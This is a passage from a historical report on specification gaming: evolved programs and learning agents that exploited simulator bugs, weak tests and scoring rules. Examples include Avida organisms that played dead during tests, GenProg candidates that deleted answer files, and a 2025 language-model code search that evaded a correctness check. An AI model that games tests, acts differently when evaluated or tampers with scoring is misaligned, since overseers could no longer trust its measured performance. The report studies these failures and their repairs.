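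Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler fault in a simulator for soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution then produced creatures with only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The energy this added made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum body size, adjusted the calculation of the time step, and added damping where a creature touched the ground.

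Krcah and Cheney had both published their experiments before 2018, so the work itself is not known only from recollection.

### A move too far away

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, his students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger version of noughts and crosses, on a board with no edges. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one used a neural network evolved with SANE, a method from Miikkulainen's group. In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen had used SANE to evolve networks that beat a simple opponent at Go on a small board, without giving them any knowledge of the game.

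A neural network's outputs usually stay within a fixed range, which makes an infinite board hard to handle. The five-in-a-row entry used exponential output units, which turn an input of 5 into about 148 and an input of 10 into about 22,000, so the network could output the coordinates of squares both near and very far away.

Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many of their games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If an opponent stored the board as a square grid with one byte per square, a move 22,000 squares away in both directions would have required about 480 megabytes, far more than most computers had in 1997.

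A program that stored only the occupied squares would have survived, since two moves take up the same amount of memory however far apart they are. Limiting the board's size would also have worked. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether Miikkulainen changed the rules, or how he and the student worked out what was happening.

As with Eurisko's fleets, whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose intention we consider. The student presumably wanted to win and did so under the rules as written, while Miikkulainen presumably wanted programs that played well. But the crash had nothing to do with playing five-in-a-row, so this case is closer to Eurisko's crew of 101 than to its swarm of cheap armoured ships.

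This story first appeared in print in 2018, 21 years after the course. Miikkulainen was one of the collection's many co-authors, so the account probably comes from him. It omits the student's name and the number of wins. Evolution could favour the distant move only if the networks, while still evolving, had played against programs that crashed in this way, and the account does not specify whose programs those were.

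### Perfect landings

Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg wanted many different programs for the same job, so that a safety-critical system could run several and take a vote. The job he chose was stopping landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls how hard the drums are braked. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the program had to stop aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes, and arriving at up to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to stay within limits on the force on the cable, the force on the hook and the deceleration of the pilot.

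Every 10 metres, the program set the brake pressure for the next 10. A simulator calculated the result, and the fitness function added penalties for overrunning and for breaking each of the three limits, so a perfect program would score zero. Stopping an aircraft from 100 metres per second in 335 metres takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g. The pilot's limit was 2.8 g, which left some margin for uneven braking, but not much.

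Feldt expected the problem to take many generations to solve. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and began to suspect the simulator.

There are two versions of what he found. According to the 2018 collection, the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft, cable or pilot. Feldt (2002) writes in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* that the programs instead returned "not-a-number", or NaN, the value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Returning it at a particular point made the simulator treat the landing as a success that had taken no energy.

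The earlier version is more convincing. Feldt's programs calculated with floating-point numbers, and his system was written in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinity instead of rolling over as a whole number does. Zero force also doesn't explain why the aircraft did not run off the end and incur the overrun penalty. NaN could have avoided every penalty at once, because any test of whether NaN is greater than some limit comes out false. If the simulator tested for a stopping distance above 335 and a deceleration above 2.8, both tests would have come out false.

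NaN was also easy to produce, since the programs always had division available (Feldt 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). The two versions may describe parts of the same event, since enormous forces could have led to infinite values, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN.

Feldt writes that every program in the population soon used the exploit, which made it obvious that something was wrong. He traced one simulated landing and easily found the fault. He fixed it, checked the simulator for similar faults, and restarted the experiment. An almost instant perfect score was a strong warning sign, because in the published results, presumably from after the repair, even the best of 80 programs failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300.

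The 1998 paper states that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is used to judge every program, which makes it a "single point of failure". By 2002 Feldt had started a new project based on the exploit. He reasoned that if evolving programs were so good at exposing faults in a simulator, a similar search might find faults in ordinary software, and he designed a tool that looked for tests with unusual results and showed them to the programmer.

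The exploit was on record by November 2002, about five years after it happened. A longer technical report on the experiment, from 1998, may contain an earlier mention.

### Organisms that failed to react

Charles Ofria's case is unusual because he was trying to prevent improvement. At Michigan State University, he worked with Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Avida gave these "digital organisms" numbers, and those that performed certain calculations on the numbers got more processing time, which let them copy themselves faster.

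Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and he wanted to separate that from the advantage of copying faster. He had Avida pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida deleted it, which should have kept copying speeds from ever rising.

The organisms' replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that he had been supplying the same numbers in every test. Some organisms had evolved to shut down when they received those numbers, so they looked slow in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

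The organisms didn't need to know they were being tested. Most fast mutants were fast during the test, so Avida deleted them. But if a mutation happened to make a fast organism inactive when the test numbers appeared, that organism survived and multiplied. Ofria had meant to select against speed in general, but his procedure did so only for one fixed set of numbers.

He first tried to fix this by drawing the test numbers at random from the same range as the ordinary ones, so that organisms could not distinguish the two. Copying speeds still rose. Organisms now used the random numbers to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test.

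A made-up example shows why this worked. Suppose the calculation doubles an organism's speed, so performing it half the time makes the organism about 1.5 times as fast on average. Of 1,000 such mutants, about 500 pass the test. Avida tests only new mutants, so it doesn't test exact copies of the survivors. By the time 1,000 ordinary organisms have doubled twice, to 4,000, the 500 survivors have doubled three times, also to 4,000, and after that the faster organisms outnumber the ordinary ones.

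Ofria finally dropped the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the ordinary environment and deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked because organisms no longer had a separate test in which they could behave differently.

"Specification gaming" is a reasonable label for what happened in Avida, though a debatable one because Avida has no fitness function. Ofria had written a rule for deciding which organisms survived, and the organisms satisfied it in a way that defeated its purpose.

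Zimmer (2005) told the first half of the story in the magazine *Discover*, long before the 2018 collection. The article describes the repeated test numbers and the organisms' response to them much as the collection does, and it quotes Ofria's explanation that the organisms played dead. It was a cover story in February 2005, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Avida in Discover Magazine* (2005). The random strategy and the two repairs come from the collection.

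### Patches that passed the tests

GenProg evolves software patches and scores each candidate by the number of the user's tests it passes. Programmers usually write such tests to catch the mistakes that people make, so the tests leave out many things that no person would do.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. A test of this kind might check that each number is no larger than the next. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no two numbers in the wrong order. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out this version.

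In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but their code showed that they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files. The fitness function gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare, so every candidate that ran afterwards got one too.

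This is closer to H59's false credit than to the empty list, because the candidate interfered with the scoring instead of just satisfying a weak test. But H59 gained credit for itself, whereas this candidate also gave its competitors a perfect score. Once they all had the same score, selection could not favor this candidate, or a correct program, over the others.

A third project limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs that ran forever. Some candidates evolved to sleep forever, which used no processor time, so they never reached the limit.

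Better tests and bans on certain actions closed the loopholes, and GenProg then produced working patches. Lehman and colleagues cite sources from before 2018 for all three stories. In 2025, Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models wrote code for graphics chips, similarly exploited a memory flaw in its evaluator to avoid a correctness check.

### What experts forgot to mention

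Some evolved solutions exploited no bugs and broke no rules, but were absurd for the same reason as Dantzig's bouillon cubes. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good as the best designs from an earlier optimisation method. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps like the hollow, ball-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between atoms. The best solution put all the atoms at the same point. A formula that works at ordinary distances can give nonsense at a distance of zero, which nobody had thought to exclude. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next run produced another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and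 they ended the collaboration.

Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They used a standard measure of how well the waves aligned, and evolution produced layouts with very high scores. An expert saw that these layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that no geologist would have accepted. The measure had presumably served geologists well because they applied it only to layouts they already considered plausible.

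Schoenauer had published the expert's verdict and Gagné had published the lens design before the collection appeared. Punch's story seems to have been unpublished, and the exchange with the physicists reads as if it had been retold many times.

### From event to publication

Researchers had little reason to write these failures down. A simulator bug was an embarrassment or a delay, and once they had fixed it, they could report the experiment that worked. Feldt quotes Peter Bentley, another researcher in the field, complaining that such bugs "are never reported in any publication". Bentley was exaggerating, since Sims had described some in 1994, but the lack of reporting explains why so many of the details come from a collection that Lehman and colleagues released in 2018 and published in a journal only in 2020.

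Comparing earlier and later versions of Feldt's and Ofria's stories gives a rough check on how accurately such accounts are retold. Ofria's changed very little between 2005 and 2018. Feldt's kept the same outline, in which evolved programs broke the simulator's arithmetic, got perfect scores, and led him to the fault. But NaN became a number that rolled over to zero, and the runway in the 1998 paper became an aircraft carrier. These discrepancies arose even though Feldt, who ran the experiment, was a co-author of the collection.

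The five-in-a-row story has no earlier version to compare it with. Its outline is credible, because the crash follows from an ordinary way of storing a board and anybody could reproduce it. The exponential units are also an oddly specific detail to invent. But if Feldt's story is a fair guide, one or two technical details may be wrong, and the collection gives no code or match results to check them against.

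Published papers from the time give population sizes, scoring formulas and failure rates, so readers can work out that Floreano and Mondada's robot scored nothing for spinning. The later anecdotes usually cover only the objective, the trick and the fact that the researchers fixed the problem. They rarely include how long the trick went unnoticed, how many runs it affected, or whether the first repair was enough. Ofria's account is more useful than most here because it includes a repair that failed.

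## How did practitioners explain and repair these failures?

Researchers usually traced a failure to the part of the experiment that their own field studied, and repaired that part. Reinforcement learning researchers blamed the reward, while evolutionary robotics researchers blamed the simulator or the search.

Ng, Harada and Russell called the known failures of shaping "bugs" and attributed them to extra rewards that were not derived from a potential function. On this account, the learning method had worked, but the designer had written one part of the reward function badly. Krakovna and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2020 for a boat-racing agent that earned extra reward for hitting green blocks and went in circles to hit more of them.

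Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, objected that reinforcement learning hides designers' extensive knowledge of a task in the reward function, often in an ad hoc way. Her remedy was to give robots more rewards, with a separate one for each goal and "progress estimators" that rewarded measurable progress towards a goal and penalized losing ground. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward for riding towards the goal had no penalty for moving away from it.

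In one of Mataric's experiments, four robots had to collect pucks and take them home. They had to learn when to use each of five behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting) across 16 possible situations, defined by four yes-or-no facts such as whether a robot was holding a puck. Mataric measured how much of the correct policy they learned by comparing their behaviour with a hand-written policy. A robot that earned progress rewards without delivering pucks would have done badly on this measure. Most designers don't have a correct policy to compare against, and if they did, they might not need the robot to learn.

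People who evolved robot controllers worried more about simulators. In 1992 Rodney Brooks of MIT warned of "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors are so hard to simulate. Craig Reynolds, who had evolved programs that steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles, gave a different reason for failure in 1994. He said that brittle solutions are easier to evolve than robust ones, and that evolution can fit a small set of unchanging tests too closely. If Reynolds was right, evolution could produce bad controllers even in a perfect simulator if they were tested in too few situations.

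In their 2000 textbook *Evolutionary Robotics*, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano wrote that evolution tends to take the easiest route to a high score. This produces loopholes when the easiest route is one the designer doesn't want, but it can also be useful. Nolfi had evolved robots that had to stay near small cylinders and avoid walls. A neural network had great difficulty telling the two apart from a single set of sensor readings, but the evolved robots didn't have to. They moved back and forth in front of whatever they met, in a way that kept them beside cylinders and took them away from walls.

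### Reward the goal, not the method

In *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advised designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a designer should reward a chess program only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise the program might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

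For example, suppose a chess program earns 10 points for a win, plus the usual value of each piece it captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. It would earn 11 points for taking one pawn and then giving checkmate, but 25 for taking 25 points' worth of pieces and then losing. Raising the reward for a win to 1,000 would make any win better than any loss, because the opponent has a limited number of pieces. Even then, the program would have a reason to postpone an easy checkmate until it had taken all the other pieces.

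The rule is hard to follow when rewards are rare, as they were for Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argues for extra rewards more generally. A person looking for a room in an unfamiliar building already knows what elevators do and how room numbers work, while an agent may get only its coordinates. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 states, and thirty give more than a billion. Laud quotes a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, who concluded that agents would have to stop learning from a blank slate to solve highly complex problems.

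Sutton and Barto's answer was to put prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Wiewiora, who called shaping "powerful but precarious", showed that using potential-based rewards is equivalent to setting initial value estimates, so these rewards are compatible with the rule. The rule conflicts only with bonuses that can change which policy is best, and those are the bonuses that caused the failures.

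The designer also has to know how to express the goal, which is harder. Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry on reward shaping states that there is "usually an obvious natural reward for any problem", such as winning a game or making a profit. This is true of chess, but profit is a less safe reward because a trading program can raise this year's profit by taking risks that lead to losses later. Speed seems a natural reward for walking, but Sims's creatures could reach high speeds by falling over.

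Nolfi and Floreano made a similar distinction between fitness functions. For a legged robot, one function might score how fast the legs swing, and another might score how far the robot travels. The second leaves more of the method to evolution and more room for surprises. A designer who follows Sutton and Barto's rule therefore avoids one kind of gaming but still has to check for loopholes in the simulator and in the measure of success.

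### Testing the effect of noise

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), tested whether random noise could stop evolution from exploiting a simulator. They simulated a Khepera, the small two-wheeled robot that Floreano and Mondada had used, and based the simulation on measurements of a real one. They then evolved neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to drive around a square arena with 50-centimetre sides without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to find a desk lamp.

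For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and five times with twice that amount. Each run started with 64 random networks and made 1,000 fitness evaluations, each based on two trials of 20 simulated seconds. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot. They scored each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched:

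| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Finding the lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Finding the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The match was best with realistic noise in both tasks. The researchers assigned the scores themselves, and each average covers only five runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The individual failures are stronger evidence because they show how networks exploited both too little noise and too much.

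In a simulation without noise, one network drove around the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees at each wall. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route. The network was also "blind" on one side, and the robot hit objects. Brooks's explanation and Reynolds's both fit this case, because the simulator was wrong about the wheels and never varied the situation enough to reveal the weakness.

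In simulation with double noise, one network found the lamp almost perfectly, but the real robot jittered from side to side, approached slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The network used one light sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, neither sensor got quite enough light to drive its wheel. In simulation, the heavy noise sometimes raised both readings at once and moved the robot forward, but the real sensors were not noisy enough to do this. The network scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how well the real robot's behaviour matched it.

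Noise did not fix the fitness function. Jakobi and colleagues had changed Floreano and Mondada's formula so that left and right turns cancelled out, hoping for robots that would turn both ways to avoid obstacles. Only two of the 15 obstacle-avoiding networks did so, and they got the highest behaviour scores, 8 each. The rest mostly turned one way or followed walls.

The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that errors are correlated within some groups of real sensors. Controllers evolved with partly correlated noise transferred better to a real robot. A designer who adds noise therefore has to measure the robot carefully, and may have to do so again for the next robot.

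### Leaving things out of the simulator

Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that much of the work of making a simulator accurate can be avoided, because it has to be accurate only about the things a controller relies on. The designer chooses a small set of real features, models them roughly, and makes everything else too unreliable for a controller to use.

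The random changes have to happen between trials. The network that needed double noise could rely on it because every trial had the same amount. If some trials had been quiet and others noisy, it would have failed in the quiet ones and scored lower on average than a network that coped with both. Jakobi also varied the modelled features slightly so that controllers would tolerate small errors in the model.

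His first test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator contained two straight corridors instead of a T-junction, because the sensor readings at a junction are complicated. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing a wall.

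The simulated maze had a continuous wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. The program therefore varied the simulated sensors' readings for that part of the wall between trials, making them maximum, low or random, so a network could succeed reliably only by ignoring those readings. It also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 centimetres, its length from 40 to 60 centimetres, and the robot's starting angle by up to 22.5 degrees either way. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code.

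Evolution took about four hours on a workstation. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded a single evolved network onto a Khepera robot and tested it 60 times in corridors of three widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, which was narrower than any in the simulator.

The method requires the designer to list everything in the simulator that has no counterpart in reality, and Jakobi warns that such features can be hard to spot. Evolving controllers can still exploit any that the designer misses. If the designer adds too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. The method also excludes good solutions that depend on real features that the simulator leaves out.

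Researchers could also avoid simulators. Floreano and Mondada evolved their controllers on a real robot, but 100 generations took 65 hours. Nolfi and his colleagues evolved controllers in simulation first, then continued for a few generations on the robot. The controllers did badly when they first moved to the robot but soon recovered.

### Penalties, changing rewards and inspection

Adding a penalty is the easiest repair, but the designer has to choose its size. Suppose a cyclist starts beside the goal but on the wrong side of a fence, and must ride ten steps away to a gate and ten steps back. Each step towards the goal earns 3 points, each step away loses 15, and reaching the goal earns 100. The cyclist loses 150 points on the way out, then earns 30 on the way back and 100 at the goal. That is a net loss of 20, so standing still would score higher. The penalty prevents circling but also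 keeps the cyclist from reaching the goal. A penalty of 3, equal to the bonus, would avoid this.

Another approach is to change the bonus rewards during training, as an animal trainer does. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, observe that fixed bonuses cannot express some kinds of prior knowledge. In their "dynamic shaping", the agent's early experience helps determine the bonuses. They compared this method with fixed bonuses and with no bonuses on a simulated two-legged walker, and varied how accurate the designer's prior knowledge was. They concluded that dynamic shaping could greatly improve learning "in the appropriate context".

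Laud later explained that good bonuses help by shortening the "reward horizon", the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. His ideal bonus is how much better the new state is than the old one, which lets the agent judge an action after a single step. Designers can only approximate this bonus, as with the ideal potential. A bonus that changes during training is also harder to check, because a loophole may exist for only part of the training.

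None of these repairs replaced human inspection, and researchers found most of the failures that way. Dantzig tasted the bouillon, Krcah watched his jumping creatures, and Feldt traced a landing step by step. Inspection requires no theory and can catch mistakes that nobody anticipated. But it takes time and sometimes an expert. Schoenauer, for example, needed someone who knew what underground rock looks like. Inspection also works poorly when the result looks good. Lenat's team were pleased with H59's rating until they examined what the heuristic was doing.

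### Learning the goal from behaviour

All these repairs still require the designer to write the objective. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes good behaviour and works out a reward function that would explain it. One of their reasons was that a designer may have only a rough idea of which reward function would produce the behaviour they want.

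Suppose an expert's policy is known, and call the expert's action in every state action 1. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R contains the unknown rewards, one for each state. P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's action and another action, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore means that, from every state, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as another action does.

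For example, suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and at each step the expert can stay or change rooms. The expert always goes to B and stays there. The condition then reduces to R_B ≥ R_A. Rewards of 0 and 1 for A and B satisfy it, and so do 99 and 100. Rewards of 0 for both rooms also satisfy it, because every policy is then optimal.

To choose among these answers, Ng and Russell looked for rewards that made the expert's action better than the next-best action by as much as possible. They also capped the rewards' size and otherwise preferred small or zero rewards. This is a linear program, like Dantzig's diet, with rewards as the unknowns instead of quantities of food.

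This method could have ruled out the cyclist's faulty bonus. If a person had demonstrated riding straight to the goal, any reward function that made circling better would have failed the condition. But some ambiguity always remains, because potential-based changes to the reward don't change the best behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) analyses this ambiguity and explains why combining different kinds of data, or behaviour from several tasks, can reduce it.

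In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng wrote that designers often adjusted a reward function by hand until the agent behaved as they wanted, and that the difficulty of specifying rewards was a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning. They gave the example of a good driver, who balances speed, distance from other cars, lane changes and many other factors, but would find it very hard to give each a numerical weight.

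Their algorithm did not need to find the right weights. It assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the list of weights w has a length of at most 1. For each policy π it calculated μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ε

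for every allowed w. The learner is then nearly as good as the expert whatever the true weights are.

The guarantee covers only the chosen features. If these include collisions and lanes but not braking, a learner can match the expert's totals while braking violently. The algorithm also copies whatever the expert does. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving tests, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learner did the same. Inverse reinforcement learning reduces the need to write down a goal, but somebody still has to choose the features and the demonstrations.

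### Separating the designer's goal from the agent's reward

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto questioned another assumption in 2009, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Designers had generally used one function both to express what they wanted and to train the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto used two. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history from the designer's point of view, and a reward function R guides its learning. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

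R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from R, and E averages over the environments it might face.

In one of their experiments, fitness counted only the time steps when the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward functions also took thirst into account, although fitness did not. This is an exception to Sutton and Barto's rule, because relieving thirst is part of how the agent avoids hunger. An agent that could work out the best policy would need only the fitness function as its reward, but a limited learner can do better with a different one.

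Barto, Singh and Lewis place the work in research on curiosity and other forms of intrinsic motivation, which began in the early 1990s. It was not mainly a response to reward bugs, but it gave researchers a precise way to describe them. The circling cyclist, for example, had a high R and a low F. The work also offered a way to prevent such bugs, by testing reward functions and keeping those that led to high fitness. This requires training many agents, and it shifts the optimization pressure to F. If F has a loophole, a thorough search may well find a reward function that leads agents to exploit it.

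### Goodhart and Kerr

Economists and management researchers already had general accounts of the problem. In a 1975 discussion of the money supply, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The same year, Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a paper on organisations. He pointed out that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research.

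Kerr's paper matches reward bugs more closely than Goodhart's point does. Kerr observed that monkeys, rats and people all try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often neglecting everything else. He blamed bad reward systems partly on a fascination with objective criteria and too much attention to behaviour that is easy to see. A cyclist's distance from its goal is both objective and easy to see. Goodhart's point applies to the wave-alignment measure that Schoenauer's evolved rock layouts exploited.

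The researchers who dealt with these failures seem to have made little use of Goodhart's or Kerr's paper. Neither appears among the 18 works that Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey cite. Mataric's short 1996 paper cites only her own group's work, and the six items of further reading in Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry are all about reinforcement learning. This is a small sample, and other researchers may have cited them. By 2016, Amodei and colleagues were using Goodhart's law to explain reward hacking.

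Reading Kerr might not have changed much. Randløv and Alstrøm could have learned from him that their reward was dangerous, but not how to write a better one, which the potential-based theorem could have shown them. An earlier connection might also have made it obvious that a badly rewarded cyclist, an evolved patch that returned an empty list and a professor who neglected teaching had something in common.

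### Local bugs or a known problem?

On one reading of this history, practitioners saw these failures only as local bugs. They called them bugs, repaired one reward or simulator at a time, and often left the failures out of their papers. The fields also had different remedies. A reader of Jakobi would have learned to randomise the simulator, and a reader of Ng, Harada and Russell would have learned to base shaping rewards on potentials, but neither would have learned much about the other problem.

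The opposite reading is that practitioners understood the problem well and had no reason to be alarmed by it. Sutton and Barto put a general warning in their introductory textbook, and the preface thanks both Randløv and Russell for comments on drafts, so some of these researchers were clearly in contact. The preface also describes a learning system that adapts its behaviour to "maximize a special signal from its environment". Anyone who thinks of learning this way can see that the signal and the designer's goal might differ. In the 2003 edition of their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig described a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the dirt it picks up, and so dumps the dirt back on the floor to collect it again.

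Jakobi also saw this weakness outside robotics and simulation. He compared brittle controllers to a neural network that the US military had supposedly trained to recognise tanks, but which had learned only to tell morning photographs from afternoon ones. The tank story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have traced it to a documented experiment.

The second reading fits the evidence better, at least from the late 1990s onwards, because people don't usually respond to isolated bugs with textbook warnings, a theorem and a new research problem. Still, practitioners mostly understood the problem as one of simulators and shaping rewards, and often treated the main objective as "natural". Abbeel and Ng's complaint about having to specify rewards at all came relatively late.

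The researchers' lack of alarm is understandable, since they could usually see that something had gone wrong, fix it and start again. An evolutionary run by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey took about an hour or less, and when the network that relied on double noise failed, a robot less than six centimetres across backed into a wooden wall.

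## How did these stories become arguments about AI risk?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in print in 1960 that a machine might faithfully pursue the wrong purpose. Of the cases in this report, only Dantzig's diet had happened by then, and Dantzig did not publish that story until 1990.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility, and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

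Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He also gave the milder example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles.

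Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which always grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener expected bad results whenever people gave a machine an incomplete account of what they wanted. If the machine was also too fast to stop, he wrote, they had better be quite sure its purpose was the one they really desired and not "a colorful imitation of it".

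Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them.

Samuel's reply counters the idea that machines will develop wills of their own, but Wiener's argument did not depend on that idea. Dantzig's computer had no will, and it prescribed him 500 gallons of vinegar because it did exactly what he had specified, which was different from what he wanted. Samuel overlooked this difference when he wrote "as specified in advance."

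Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), which comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, describes Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified. It also quotes Wiener's view from 1952, when he still thought that the only dangers came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener meant this as reassurance, but it also describes the vinegar case well.

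Some later writers on AI risk seem to have reached similar conclusions independently of Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Wiener's article strongly overlaps with the forum's discussions.

### Which stories people used

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, included wireheading among the ways an AI's goals could fail in *Creating Friendly AI*, a long 2001 design proposal. In 2008 he used two stories about real programs, for quite different purposes.

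One was Eurisko. Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and asked why a program that could rewrite its own heuristics had not kept getting better. He answered that it lacked the kind of insight that lets people skip most of a search. He was arguing about how fast an AI might improve itself, so the loopholes in Traveller's rules mattered little to his argument. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), another LessWrong post, complained that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results. It asked whether the program might have been a Clever Hans, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

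The other was the story of the army's tank detector, which Yudkowsky told in a book chapter on AI and global risk. In his version, the neural network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, while in Jakobi's it had learned to tell mornings from afternoons. The discrepancy is one more reason to suspect that the story is a legend. Yudkowsky's point was that the network had passed its tests, because the photographs the researchers had kept back for testing shared the same accidental pattern as the training photographs. The fault appeared only on new photographs.

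The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought Eurisko's self-crediting rule, H59, into the discussion of AI risk. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would develop the same tendencies, such as improving themselves and protecting their goals. He argued that they would also guard against "counterfeit utility", a high score without the achievement it is supposed to measure. He cited Eurisko as a system that had failed to do this.

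Omohundro says the rule looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, whereas Lenat wrote that it added its name to valuable conjectures or, in his earlier version, concepts. Omohundro calls the rule a parasite, as Miller and Drexler had done, and compares its behavior to parasitism in corporations. He omits the rating of 999 and the protected code with which Lenat repaired the program.

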